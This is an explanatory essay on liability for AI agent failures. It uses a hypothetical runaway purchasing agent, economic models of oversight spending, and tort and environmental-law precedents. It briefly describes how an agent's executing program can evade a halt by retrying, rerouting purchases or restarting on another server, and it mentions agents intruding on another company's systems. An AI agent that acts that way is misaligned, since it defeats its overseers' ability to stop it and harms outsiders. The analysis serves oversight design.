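# Should whoever can halt an AI agent also bear its losses?

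## Who can stop an AI agent, and who pays when it fails

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions, such as running code or spending money, with little human involvement at each step. Several firms are usually involved in building and running one agent. The developer builds the model or agent and usually controls its updates. The deployer puts the agent to work and gives it permissions, such as access to a purchasing account. A cloud host often supplies the computers, and another firm may supply the people who monitor the agent. The firm that could stop a failing agent is often not the one that pays for the damage. Some legal scholars and policy advisers want whoever controls the agent to bear the losses. Whether that would help depends largely on how it affects oversight investment, which is the money and effort that firms spend on monitoring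 an agent and on being able to stop it.

### An overnight failure

In a hypothetical case, a retailer with forty garden shops uses a purchasing agent to restock its shelves. The agent runs on a developer's model, the retailer rents servers from a cloud host, and a contractor's staff watch the agent's activity overnight. At 11:30 one evening, a supplier changes its catalog so that quantities refer to pallets instead of single items. The agent keeps entering quantities as single items. By 6 a.m. it has placed $3 million in orders, compared with about $60,000 on a normal night.

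The retailer resells some of the stock and cancels what it can, but still loses $1.6 million. Suppliers and trucking firms that had already bought materials and booked drivers lose another $400,000. The total loss is $2 million.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | How fast | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer (deployer) | Every order, though nobody looks until morning | The agent's purchasing account and other permissions | Minutes, once a manager is awake | $1,533,000, after the payments from the contractor and developer |
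| Contractor | Order totals and alerts as they happen | Nothing; its staff may only phone the retailer's duty manager | Minutes to raise the alarm, then a wait for the manager | At most $27,000, three months of its fees |
| Cloud host | Processor load, network traffic and the bill | The servers that run the agent's program | Seconds | Nothing for the bad orders; a credit to the retailer if it cuts off service wrongly |
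| Developer | The volume of requests to its model, and the model's known weaknesses | The model's answers, for this customer or for all customers | Minutes, once someone complains | At most $40,000, one year of its fees |

A party's loss share is the fraction of the harm it pays for after contracts and insurance. Even if the contractor and the developer pay up to their limits, the retailer's loss share is about 77 percent. The suppliers and trucking firms bear 20 percent, the developer 2 percent, the contractor 1.35 percent and the host nothing.

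Several of these parties could have interrupted the agent, but none could have reversed what it had already done that night. A model only produces output. A separate program reads that output and carries out the instructions in it, here by submitting orders through the retailer's account. That program is ordinary software, so revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection will halt it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) lists six places where someone can intervene, from the model down to the electricity supply, and finds a gap at each. If the developer stops the model from answering, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the retailer blocks one supplier's website, the program may retry or buy through another. If the host shuts down one server, the program can start again on a different one. Cutting the power can destroy the records that would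 explain what went wrong.

None of these measures recalls an order that has already gone out, so the speed of a halt matters. If the bad orders went out at an even rate, a halt at 1 a.m. would still have left the retailer with almost $700,000 of them.

### Access, information and authority

Halting capacity is the ability to notice that an agent is failing and interrupt it in time. It has three parts. Access is the technical means to interrupt the agent. Information is what a party needs to know to tell a failing agent from a working one. Authority is the contractual or legal right to act on that knowledge.

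The host in the example has access, since it can switch off the servers within seconds, but it cannot tell a ruinous order from a sensible one because both are a few kilobytes of encrypted traffic. The contractor has the information but can only use it to make a phone call. The retailer's duty manager has access and authority but is asleep. The developer can cut off the model but does not know how many bags of compost forty garden shops sell in April.

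Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is similarly scattered across real supply chains. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. The firms using an agent know their own business but may never hear of a weakness the developer has found, most likely because the developer treats it as a commercial secret. Other risks arise only when one firm's component interacts with another's. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only after someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting. Fuller disclosure would therefore help with weaknesses that developers keep secret, but would do little about risks that nobody has seen yet.

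People can also hold authority without information. A manager may have to approve every large purchase while seeing only a summary that leaves out the affected accounts. Escalation, the step at which an agent hands a decision to a person, is useful only if everyone knows what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence comes with it and whether the agent stops in the meantime. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public artifacts on AI agents and found that only 7 clearly described escalation. Firms may have fuller internal procedures than they publish, so the count is better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what firms do.

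Perez tried to measure what is usually missing when nobody halts an AI system. Two AI models coded 1,213 incidents of harm from AI systems of all kinds, drawn from the public AI Incident Database, and Perez settled many of their disagreements. In 972 incidents, about 80 percent, nobody halted the system. A halt was available but unused in 340 of those. In the other 632, a halt was possible in principle, but legal authority was lacking in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among AI agents, technology was lacking more often than legal authority, in 30 of 35 cases.

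That last figure is weak evidence for claims about purchasing software, because only 6 of the 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and 8 involved robots. The database also collects failures, so it would seldom include a halt that prevented harm. The large count for legal authority depends heavily on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a gap in the law.

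A party can have all three parts of halting capacity and still not use them. Perez cites an aviation study in which pilots broke off only about 3 percent of the unstable landing approaches they should have abandoned. A lack of personal exposure cannot explain this, because pilots risk their own lives too. They may continue because most such landings end safely.

Suppose the retailer now gives the contractor a pause button and written permission to press it. The contractor then has access, information and authority, but its loss share is still 1.35 percent. The split is an arrangement like this, in which the party with halting capacity has a small loss share.

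### Losses to the deployer, losses to outsiders and false alarms

The retailer's $1.6 million loss is a deployer's loss. The retailer chose the agent, gave it a purchasing account and signed contracts with the developer, the host and the contractor, so it could have bargained for closer monitoring, or for a larger payment if the monitoring failed. The suppliers and trucking firms are outsiders who had no say over the agent and no contract with those three firms in which to ask for protection. A retailer that looks only at its own accounts will ignore their $400,000 loss unless a court or regulator makes it pay.

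Outsiders can sometimes defend themselves against an agent. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by agents before anyone knew that the agents belonged to OpenAI. But an outsider's defenses don't stop the agent from doing damage elsewhere.

The $2 million does not include the cost of stopping an agent that is working properly. If the agent had been stocking up for a holiday weekend, a pause at midnight would have left shelves empty, and the retailer might have lost $150,000 in sales. Perez argues that any rule on stopping agents must weigh mistaken stops as well as failures to stop. Coarse controls increase the harm from a mistaken stop. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not finish restoring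 access until July 1.

In the example, the host owes its customer a credit if it shuts down the servers over a false alarm but owes nothing if it misses a real problem, so its safest course is to leave the servers running.

### How law, contracts and insurance move a loss

When the victim has no contract with the party that caused the harm, tort law decides who pays. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it caused even if it was careful, while negligence makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Gabison and Xian (2025) explain in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that American courts usually apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities and to many claims about defective products, and negligence to services. Software can count as a product or a service, so either rule may apply.

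A trucking firm that sued the contractor for negligence would have to show, for example, that one employee was too few to watch thirty clients' agents, whereas under strict liability the number of employees would not matter. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Negligence claims depend on evidence of who did what, and the firms being sued may hold that evidence. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns against treating missing logs as neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging.

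An AI agent has no money, so someone else has to bear the cost of any fault assigned to it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, illustrates this with three participants who assigned 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI system. If the deployer is liable for the AI system as an employer is for an employee, the deployer's share rises to 55 percent. If some of the 15 percent goes to the victim instead, the victim receives less compensation.

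Contracts then shift losses among the firms that sign them. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the retailer had indemnified the developer and the suppliers won $400,000 from the developer, the retailer would have to reimburse the developer. A liability cap, such as the contractor's $27,000 cap or the developer's $40,000 cap, limits what one party can recover from the other. Neither term normally binds outsiders, who can still sue for the full amount.

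Insurance moves a loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium. A policy that paid the retailer $500,000 would cut its share of the loss from about 77 percent to about 52 percent, and the insurer might then raise the premium or insist on better monitoring. None of these arrangements guarantees that the party responsible for a loss can pay it. A contractor with $50,000 and no insurance is judgment-proof against a $400,000 claim, meaning too poor to pay for the harm it may cause.

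### The strong and the weak form of the proposal

In the strong form of the proposal, the party that can halt the agent bears the whole loss, so the contractor with the pause button would owe $2 million. In the weak form, that party bears a share large enough to change what it spends on oversight. The contractor might owe $200,000, with the retailer and the developer covering the rest.

A group of experts advising the European Commission came close to the strong form in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the group wanted strict liability to fall on the person who controls the risk of operating the technology and benefits from it. The benefit condition matters here because the contractor earns $108,000 a year from the retailer, probably far less than the retailer hopes to gain from the agent. SCL's *Liability for AI*, another summary of the experts' report, notes that a firm supplying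 the technical framework may have more control than the owner or user, so the liable party could be a developer or a host. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025) also favors a single responsible operator for high-risk systems.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) is nearer to the weak form. It would place each risk on the party best positioned to prevent, monitor or control it. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's permissions and for missing logs, the platform where the agent acts for careless security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. The paper presents this as a useful principle and acknowledges that its economic model does not point to one particular liability rule. The law professor Anat Lior similarly argues in Axios that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but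 that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

The strong form requires one identifiable party that can halt the agent, and on the original facts of the garden-shop case there was no such party. Reed and colleagues object on this ground to placing every obligation on one firm, which would then be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They would keep primary responsibility with the firm using the agent and add duties for its suppliers. Microsoft, which sells cloud hosting, funded their research, though their conclusion does little to excuse suppliers.

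The proposal's efficiency is a separate question from its fairness. An efficient rule keeps down the combined cost of harm, oversight and false alarms. Economists often look for such a rule by identifying the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The contractor could hire a second night employee for $60,000 a year, but it has little reason to when its payments are capped at $27,000, even if that employee would catch a $2 million error.

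Fairness concerns who deserves to pay. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a developer whose design hides an agent's actions from the user cannot avoid liability by citing the user's failure to intervene. That argument would have force even if the user could have stopped the agent with almost no effort or expense. Conversely, charging a blameless host might be efficient if hosts could learn to spot runaway agents at little expense, but it might still strike many people as unjust.

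Direct evidence about AI agents is scarce. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) treats the division of duties to monitor, intervene and compensate as a problem that researchers have yet to solve. Three older or better documented industries offer comparisons:

- Staffing agencies are informative because the host employer, the firm at whose site and under whose direction an agency worker works, can stop a dangerous job while the agency typically buys the injury insurance.
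- Self-driving cars are informative because staff at a distance can advise, move or stop a vehicle in which they do not ride, and public records of crashes and stoppages give some idea of how well this works.
- Cloud services are informative because a provider controls systems whose failure can cost its customers far more than their contracts allow them to recover.

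## Economic models of oversight when someone else pays

If the contractor in the garden-shop case had a pause button, it could prevent most of a $2 million loss, but its contract would still cap its payments at $27,000. Economists have modeled such problems since the 1960s, usually for road accidents and dangerous products. Their models help explain how much less a party spends on oversight when it bears only a small share of the loss, and when the parties can fix the problem themselves by contract.

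### How a small loss share lowers spending

Suppose an unwatched agent would cause an expected loss of 100, meaning the average loss over many similar cases. If a party spends x on oversight, the expected loss falls to 100/(1 + x). The first unit of spending cuts the loss to 50, the second to about 33, and each further unit prevents less than the one before.

A party with loss share s pays for all of its oversight but only part of the loss, so its expected cost is x + 100s/(1 + x). It will keep spending as long as another dollar of oversight saves it more than a dollar. Each small increase in x saves it 100s/(1 + x)² per unit spent. Setting that saving equal to 1 gives the amount the party chooses:

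x = 10√s − 1, or zero if that is negative

| Loss share | Spending on oversight | Expected loss | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| 25% | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| 4% | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| 1% or less | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A party that bears the whole loss spends 9 and still expects a loss of 10, because further prevention would cost more than it saved. The total cost is 19. A party that bears only 1.35 percent of the loss, the garden-shop contractor's share, spends 0.16, and the total cost rises to about 86.

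In this example, raising the loss share from 4 to 25 percent cuts the total cost by 27, and raising it further to 100 percent cuts it by only another 5. That favors the weak form of the proposal, but the result depends on a party being able to buy oversight in small amounts. If the only option is a monitoring team that costs 20 and lowers the expected loss from 100 to 20, a party will hire the team only if its share of the 80 saved is worth more than 20. This requires a loss share above 25 percent, so raising the share from 4 to 20 percent would not change the party's decision.

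*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the loss-share idea to firms that deploy AI. In its model, a deployer's effort to verify what its agents do falls to zero as its share of the harm approaches zero. The paper also points out that one firm's verification produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other firms can use. A deployer that paid for all the harm its agents caused might therefore still spend too little on verification, because it would not profit from what its competitors learned.

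### When two parties can both reduce the loss

The retailer in the garden-shop case could also have protected itself, for example by setting a spending limit on the purchasing account. Economists use models of bilateral care when both parties' precautions matter. John Prather Brown published an early formal model in 1973.

Suppose one party spends x, the other spends y, and the expected loss is 100/((1 + x)(1 + y)). The approximate results are as follows.

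| How the parties divide the loss | First party spends | Second party spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| 80% and 20% | 5.8 | 0.7 | 15.1 |
| 50% and 50% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 12.7 |
| Lowest possible total | 3.6 | 3.6 | 11.9 |

When one party bears all the losses, the other has no reason to spend money preventing them. The strong form of the proposal would therefore remove a retailer's reason to set a spending limit, even when doing so would be cheap. Splitting losses equally works much better, but both parties still spend too little because each pays the full cost of its precautions and receives only half the savings. Giving one party a larger share of the losses would strengthen its incentive and weaken the other's.

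Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same difficulty among people who work together and divide what they produce. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost and cannot see how careful you are. A team works efficiently only if each member keeps working until the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds to the team's output. Members will do that only if they receive the full value of what they add. But their shares of an extra dollar must add up to one dollar, so they cannot each receive all of it.

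This argument covers only sharing rules that change smoothly with output. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof for every rule. If output falls slightly, nobody knows who slacked off, so the team would have to cut everyone's pay enough to deter each person. The cuts would have to total roughly the fall in output times the number of members, but the team has lost only the fall in output itself.

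The team can solve the problem if it is willing to give up money. For example, each member could receive a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, with an outside owner keeping whatever the members do not receive. Economists call this breaking the budget. For a loss, the equivalent is to make each party pay the full amount. In the two-party example, each party would then spend 3.6 and the total cost would fall to 11.9. But together they would pay twice the actual harm, so half of the money would have to go to someone else.

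Holmstrom's problem arises because nobody can observe effort. If a court can observe it, a negligence rule may work without any extra payment. Suppose the court requires the contractor to spend 3.6 and makes it pay for the loss only if it spends less. The contractor will comply, since complying costs 3.6 and ignoring the rule would cost more than 8. The retailer then bears the remaining loss, so it also spends 3.6. For this to work, the court must know the right level of care and find out afterwards what the contractor did.

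Similar incentives can arise between agents. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which an agent can keep its own reward or give up reward to uncover a danger in another agent's task and post a warning.

### When to stop an agent

Spending on oversight happens in advance. When an alert arrives, the party watching the agent must make a separate decision about whether the agent looks dangerous enough to stop.

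Suppose a failure would cost $1 million, and stopping the agent would prevent it but cost $20,000 in interrupted business. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 2 percent, because 2 percent of $1 million is $20,000. A party that bears only some of these costs will use a different threshold.

| Share of the failure loss | Share of the stopping cost | Stops the agent when the chance of failure is above |
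|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2% |
| 100% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 100% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% |

A party that halts an agent only when the chance of failure reaches 40 percent would leave it running at 10 percent, accepting an expected loss of $100,000 to save the $20,000 cost of halting. A party with a 0.1 percent threshold would halt the agent at a 0.5 percent chance of failure, spending $20,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000. The first decision wastes an expected $80,000, and the second wastes $15,000.

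In the last row of the table, a party that bears 5 percent of both costs stops the agent at exactly the right point, because only the ratio between its two shares affects that decision. But its spending on monitoring depends on the size of its loss share, so it would still spend too little. A contract that gives a party a small share of both costs could therefore lead to good decisions about the alerts it sees, while leaving it with too few staff to see most of them.

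Liability caps can distort the decision to pause an agent even if they apply equally to both kinds of mistake. In the garden-shop case, a missed failure costs $2 million and a pause of an agent that is working properly costs $150,000. Someone who bore both costs would pause the agent once the chance of failure passed about 7 percent. If the contractor has the pause button and owes at most $27,000 for either mistake, both mistakes cost it the same amount, so it will wait to pause the agent until failure is more likely than not.

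These thresholds assume that a halt prevents the entire loss. If the halt comes late and prevents only half of it, the right threshold in the $1 million example rises from 2 to 4 percent.

### Buying oversight by contract

An overseer who bears little of the loss may still oversee well if the party that bears the loss can pay for better care. The economist Ronald Coase argued more generally, in a 1960 article on social cost, that if bargaining costs nothing and the parties can enforce their agreements, they will agree on an arrangement that minimizes their joint cost, whichever of them the law initially makes responsible.

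In the one-party example, suppose that a monitoring firm bears 4 percent of the loss and its customer bears 96 percent. Without a deal, the firm spends 1 and the customer expects to lose 48. If the firm spent 9 instead, the customer's expected loss would fall by 38.4 to 9.6, while the firm's own costs, including its share of the loss, would rise by 6.4. Both would be better off if the customer paid the firm any fee between 6.4 and 38.4 to spend the larger amount. The retailer could make this kind of deal by paying $60,000 a year for the contractor's second night employee.

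If such deals are easy to make, moving the loss to the monitoring firm may change only the price of its service. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds this possible in a model of an AI provider and the firms that buy access to its system. Making the provider liable directly increases the reward for safety spending, but it also lowers profits throughout the supply chain, which leaves less money to spend on safety. Either effect can be larger. In one version of the model, the provider raises its access fees to cover the liability, and everyone's safety spending and profits stay the same.

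Coase's argument is less reliable when the buyer cannot see what it is paying for. The retailer can check that a second employee is on the contractor's payroll, but it would struggle to check whether that employee was alert at 2 a.m. The retailer could instead ask the contractor to cover more of the loss, but then the retailer would have less reason to be careful, which brings back the problem in the two-party model.

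Contracts also tend to leave out losses to people who did not sign them. In the garden-shop case, the firms that signed contracts bear 80 percent of the loss. If they bargained perfectly among themselves, they would choose the same oversight as a single party bearing 80 percent of the loss. In the one-party example, that gives a total cost of 19.1, barely above the minimum of 19. But if outsiders bore 96 percent of the loss, the total would be 51 however well the firms bargained. Private contracts are therefore much more promising for an agent that wastes its deployer's money than for one that mostly harms strangers.

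The deal between the monitoring firm and its customer creates a joint gain of 32, so they will not make it if negotiating and checking compliance cost more than that. Contracts also cannot cover every situation. *Delegation Rights* models a user, an agent provider and a platform, each of which invests in the relationship before the three bargain over the proceeds. Their contracts cannot specify these investments, which include the user's monitoring routines and the provider's compliance work. If the platform may block the agent whenever it likes, it can demand a larger share of the proceeds once the others have invested. The user and the provider expect this and invest less from the start. Giving one party the authority to stop an agent can therefore discourage others from spending on oversight.

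Giving the user control over access eases that problem but creates another. Because the platform and outsiders bear some of the harm, the agent provider then receives only part of the benefit of making the agent safer and still invests too little in safety.

### Parties that cannot pay

Making a party bear a loss has little effect if that party cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, so they may take too little care, and may also engage in an activity they would avoid if they had to pay for all of its harm.

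They also have less reason to buy insurance. If they insured themselves for the full $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would not otherwise have to pay. Without insurance, the victims bear those losses.

If the garden-shop contractor had only $50,000 and no insurance, the strong and weak forms of the proposal would both bankrupt it, so either would give it the same incentive as bearing 2.5 percent of the loss. In the one-party example, the total cost would be about 64, which is lower than the 86 under the contractor's liability cap but far above the 19 under full liability if the contractor could pay.

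Shavell finds that negligence copes with this problem better than strict liability. A party that takes the required care owes nothing under negligence, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a payment less likely. Even a fairly poor party may therefore find it worthwhile to comply with a negligence rule. In the one-party example, a strictly liable firm with assets of 36 would spend 5 on oversight. If the law required it to spend 9 and otherwise held it liable for the loss, the firm would spend 9, because its best alternative, spending 5 and risking its assets, has an expected total cost of 11. A firm with assets below 25 would ignore the rule.

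This ranking depends on whether care uses up the firm's assets. Shavell's model assumes that care takes effort but not money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later reply, argues that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money. Most oversight of AI agents costs money, in salaries and computing. The correction is small in the one-party example, where it raises the assets a firm needs before it will comply from 25 to about 29. Still, a legislator could not safely assume that negligence always works better for thinly capitalized monitoring firms.

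Lawmakers could instead require such firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that both requirements may improve decisions about safety but may also keep out firms whose services are worth having. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is, and weakens the incentive if it cannot. An insurer could fairly easily confirm that a monitoring firm has a working pause button, but would find it harder to judge how well the firm trains the people who use it.

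The law could also extend liability to a wealthier party, such as a lender, though in some models the lender responds by giving up control over the borrower.

### The cheapest cost avoider

If bargaining fails and the parties can pay, a court still has to decide who should bear the loss. American courts often describe negligence with Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant was negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. To apply this formula to the garden-shop case, a court would have to estimate the value of a second night employee.

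Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed a simpler task for the court in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, a Spanish translation of their Yale Law Journal article. The court would ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party, the cheapest cost avoider, would be strictly liable. The court would not need to know the right number of night employees, because the liable party would have a reason to work that out.

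The article gives an example of the Hand test going wrong. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If a careless victim cannot recover anything, the injurer may do nothing and rely on the victim to spend the $50. Preventing the accident then costs $45 more than necessary. A payment between the two beforehand could solve this, as Coase's argument suggests, but strangers can seldom arrange one.

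Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledge that one party may be best placed to judge the risk and another to act on it, in which case the court must weigh their advantages against each other. In the garden-shop case, neither party was clearly the cheapest cost avoider, because the contractor was better placed to judge and the host to act. The test becomes easier to apply if the retailer gives the contractor a pause button, since the contractor then has both advantages.

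The problem is harder when several parties should take care at once. Diamond and Mirrlees (1975) point out in *On the Assignment of Liability* that when harm depends on several parties' decisions, moving the cost from one to another will not generally make all of them behave efficiently. A court deciding which of two parties should bear the cost is therefore choosing between two imperfect results. It may be able to tell which is better, but only with further assumptions about the parties and the harm.

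Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, show that the test can fail even when only one party needs to act. In their model, either of two parties can prevent the accident, but neither knows how much prevention would cost the other. The court learns both costs afterwards and holds the party with the lower cost liable.

Suppose either of two firms could prevent a loss of 100. Prevention costs each firm either 10 or 60, with equal odds. If their costs are equal, the court splits the loss between them.

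- A firm with a cost of 10 will act. If it did nothing, there would be a 50 percent chance that the other firm had the higher cost and left the whole loss of 100 to it.
- A firm with a cost of 60 will do nothing. It would pay only if the other firm also had the higher cost, and then only half of the loss, so it expects to pay 25.

If acting costs each firm 60, neither acts, and they lose 100 when spending 60 would have prevented the loss. If acting costs each firm 10, both act, and one of them wastes its money.

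Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa attribute the lack of care to the way one party's precaution also protects the other from liability. They find that fines for failing to take a required precaution work better, because a firm owes the fine whether or not an accident happens and so cannot avoid it by relying on the other firm. However, they assume an ideal regulator and set aside problems such as industry influence over the agency that sets the rules. Another solution in their model is to let a party that takes a precaution recover part of the precaution's cost.

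They also examine last clear chance, an old legal doctrine that closely resembles the strong form of the proposal. It places responsibility on whoever had the final opportunity to prevent the accident, which with AI agents would often be the party with the pause button. In their model, the doctrine generally fails to give both parties the right incentives.

Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi (2016), in *Sharing Residual Liability*, find that dividing a loss may be the best choice when the parties are similarly able to avoid the harm, or when the total burden of a risk is smaller if several people carry it. Sharing may also help when placing the whole loss on one party conflicts with other goals of the law. The first condition seems unlikely to hold in the garden-shop case, where the parties have very different abilities. The second is more plausible, since a loss that would bankrupt the contractor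 could be manageable for four firms together.

Who pays also affects how much people use an agent. *Loss-sharing between Nonnegligent Parties* (Dari-Mattiacci, Lovat and Parisi, 2014) starts from an earlier result of Shavell's about the losses that remain when everyone has taken proper care. Whoever bears those losses will limit their activity to a sensible level, and everyone else will do too much. If the contractor covered all losses for a flat fee, the retailer might let its agent place orders that were hardly worth the risk.

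### Shavell's model of autonomous vehicles

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that strict liability for manufacturers could leave the risk of accidents unchanged, even though it seems a natural rule for products that operate without a human driver. In the model, every accident involves two fully autonomous vehicles and causes $25,000 of harm to each owner, so the social cost is $50,000. The owners choose how safe a vehicle to buy and how many miles to travel in it.

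In Shavell's example, owners A and B can expect 0.15 accidents a year. A could buy a safer vehicle for an extra $1,000, which would reduce that number by 0.025. This would save society 0.025 × $50,000, or $1,250, so the vehicle would be worth buying. Without any liability, A would count only the $625 reduction in A's own expected harm and would not buy it.

Under strict manufacturer liability, A's manufacturer must pay for the harm to B, and it recovers the money by charging A a mileage fee that comes to $3,750 a year. A no longer worries about the harm to A, because B's manufacturer will pay for it. The rule therefore replaces one cost of $25,000 per accident with another of the same size. The safer vehicle would lower A's mileage fee from $3,750 to $3,125, so A would again save $625 and again decline to buy it.

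Having to pay for accidents would not lead a manufacturer to make safer vehicles, because it already had an incentive to make them fairly safe when it owed nothing. Its customers bore their own losses and would pay more for a vehicle that reduced them. Liability to other owners replaces that pressure from customers.

Shavell proposes making the manufacturer pay the $25,000 to the state instead of to the other owner. A would then pay the mileage fee and bear the harm to A, a total of $50,000 per accident. The safer vehicle would save A $1,250, so A would buy it. A would also have the right incentive to travel less, because each mile would cost A as much as it cost society. Shavell expects owners to insure themselves against their own losses.

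This remedy breaks the budget in the sense of Holmstrom's team problem, because the two sides together pay $100,000 for an accident that causes $50,000 of harm. In the model, each owner chooses separately and weighs only their own $50,000, so the double payment does not make them too cautious. If the owners could decide together, they would spend too much on safety and travel too little.

In this model, a negligence rule would also lead manufacturers to build vehicles with the right level of safety, but owners would generally choose the wrong mileage because they would not pay for the harm to others. Shavell doubts that courts could set sensible standards for every part of such a complicated product, including its software and communications. Under strict liability, the manufacturer has a reason to improve even features that no court would think to examine.

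The claim that manufacturer liability changes nothing depends on three strong assumptions: buyers know how safe each vehicle is, manufacturers compete, and the two owners suffer equal harm. If the harms differ, strict liability still has a similar effect to no liability, because owners bear half of the total harm on average. The assumption about buyers' knowledge is harder to apply to AI agents. A retailer that cannot tell a safe agent from a dangerous one puts little pressure on the developer to make it safer, so developer liability could make a difference.

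The model also covers accidents in which each side is both a cause and a victim, but in the garden-shop case the suppliers and trucking firms only suffer harm. Making the contractor or the developer pay them $400,000 would make the one that pays consider a loss it would otherwise ignore. Shavell accepts that ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well when one side only suffers harm, provided that careless victims cannot recover their losses.

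Payment to the state would also discourage reporting, because victims would receive nothing for reporting an accident and everyone involved could save money by hiding it. Shavell considers this problem manageable for autonomous vehicles because electronic systems will record their movements and the state can require reports. Many failures of AI agents would appear only in logs that the developer or the deployer controls, so the state would first need reliable access to those logs.

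## Lenders and parent companies under liability that follows control

A firm can often choose whether to have the power to stop a failing agent, though models of oversight usually treat this as fixed. The main objection to making the party that can halt an agent pay for its failures is that firms would then avoid having that power. This danger is greatest under liability that follows control, which makes a party pay only if it had, or used, the power to control the activity. American environmental law has applied versions of this rule to banks and parent companies, and changes to the law in 1996 and 1998 let economists compare how polluters behaved before and after.

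### When a switch brings liability with it

Suppose a firm could build a switch for stopping an agent. The switch costs 10 and cuts the expected loss from 100 to 30, so building it lowers the total cost to everyone from 100 to 40. The firm's own costs depend on the liability rule.

| Who is liable | Firm's cost if it builds | Firm's cost if it does not | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a firm that has a switch | 40 | 0 | No |
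| Any firm in this role, with or without a switch | 40 | 100 | Yes |
| Only a firm that lacks a reasonable switch | 10 | 100 | Yes |

Under the first rule, the firm does best without a switch, and other people bear a loss of 100. A firm that already had a switch would pay up to 30 to remove it.

Liability by role prevents that escape, but the firm can still leave the business. If the work earned it a profit of 25, a new cost of 40 would drive it out unless customers paid at least 15 more. Liability for lacking a reasonable switch costs the firm only 10, but someone else bears the remaining loss of 30, and a court has to decide what counts as a reasonable switch.

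The problem arises because a firm without control bears none of the loss. The weak form of the proposal can avoid it by giving the firm a share of the loss whether or not it has a switch. If the share is the same either way, the firm builds the switch once that share exceeds about 14 percent. The law can also assign a larger share to a firm with control. A firm that would pay 20 percent of the loss without a switch will still build one if its share with the switch stays below a third.

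Some firms would keep control even under the first rule, because control is worth more than 40 to them for other reasons. Banks may be among them, since influence over a borrower helps a bank get its money back.

### The Fleet Factors ruling and the 1996 Act

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), often called Superfund, lets the US government clean up contaminated sites or force others to do so. A broad class of parties may have to pay, as Buzbee (1996) explains in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*. Liability is strict and has no upper limit, and a party that contributed little to the pollution may owe the whole bill. An average cleanup cost $25 million to $30 million in 1995.

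The 1980 law exempted lenders that held a plant as collateral "without participating in the management" of it, but did not define participation. In an early case, *United States v. Mirabile*, a federal trial court looked at what each lender had done. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1985), one creditor had authority to take part in management but apparently never used it, and the court did not hold it liable. Another had sent advisers to the business and could still be held liable.

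In *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, went much further. Fleet had lent money to a Georgia cloth printer, taking the plant as collateral. After the printer went bankrupt and closed, Fleet had some of the equipment auctioned and hired a contractor to remove the rest. In January 1984, inspectors from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found 700 drums of toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. The cleanup cost nearly $400,000.

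The court ruled that a lender could be liable if its involvement in management was broad enough to suggest that it "could affect hazardous waste disposal decisions if it so chose," even if it had never made such a decision. This test comes close to making the ability to halt an activity grounds for liability.

The judges rejected as unfounded the objection that lenders would now avoid involvement with borrowers' waste. They expected lenders to inspect waste systems before lending, charge more where the systems were poor, and insist on improvements. They also wrote that a lender already involved enough to be liable would have a strong incentive to deal with the waste. That is a good answer for lenders who are already liable, but a lender whose involvement falls just short of liability has a reason not to increase it. The court left lenders free to monitor any part of a borrower's business,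 so they had more to fear from having authority than from having information.

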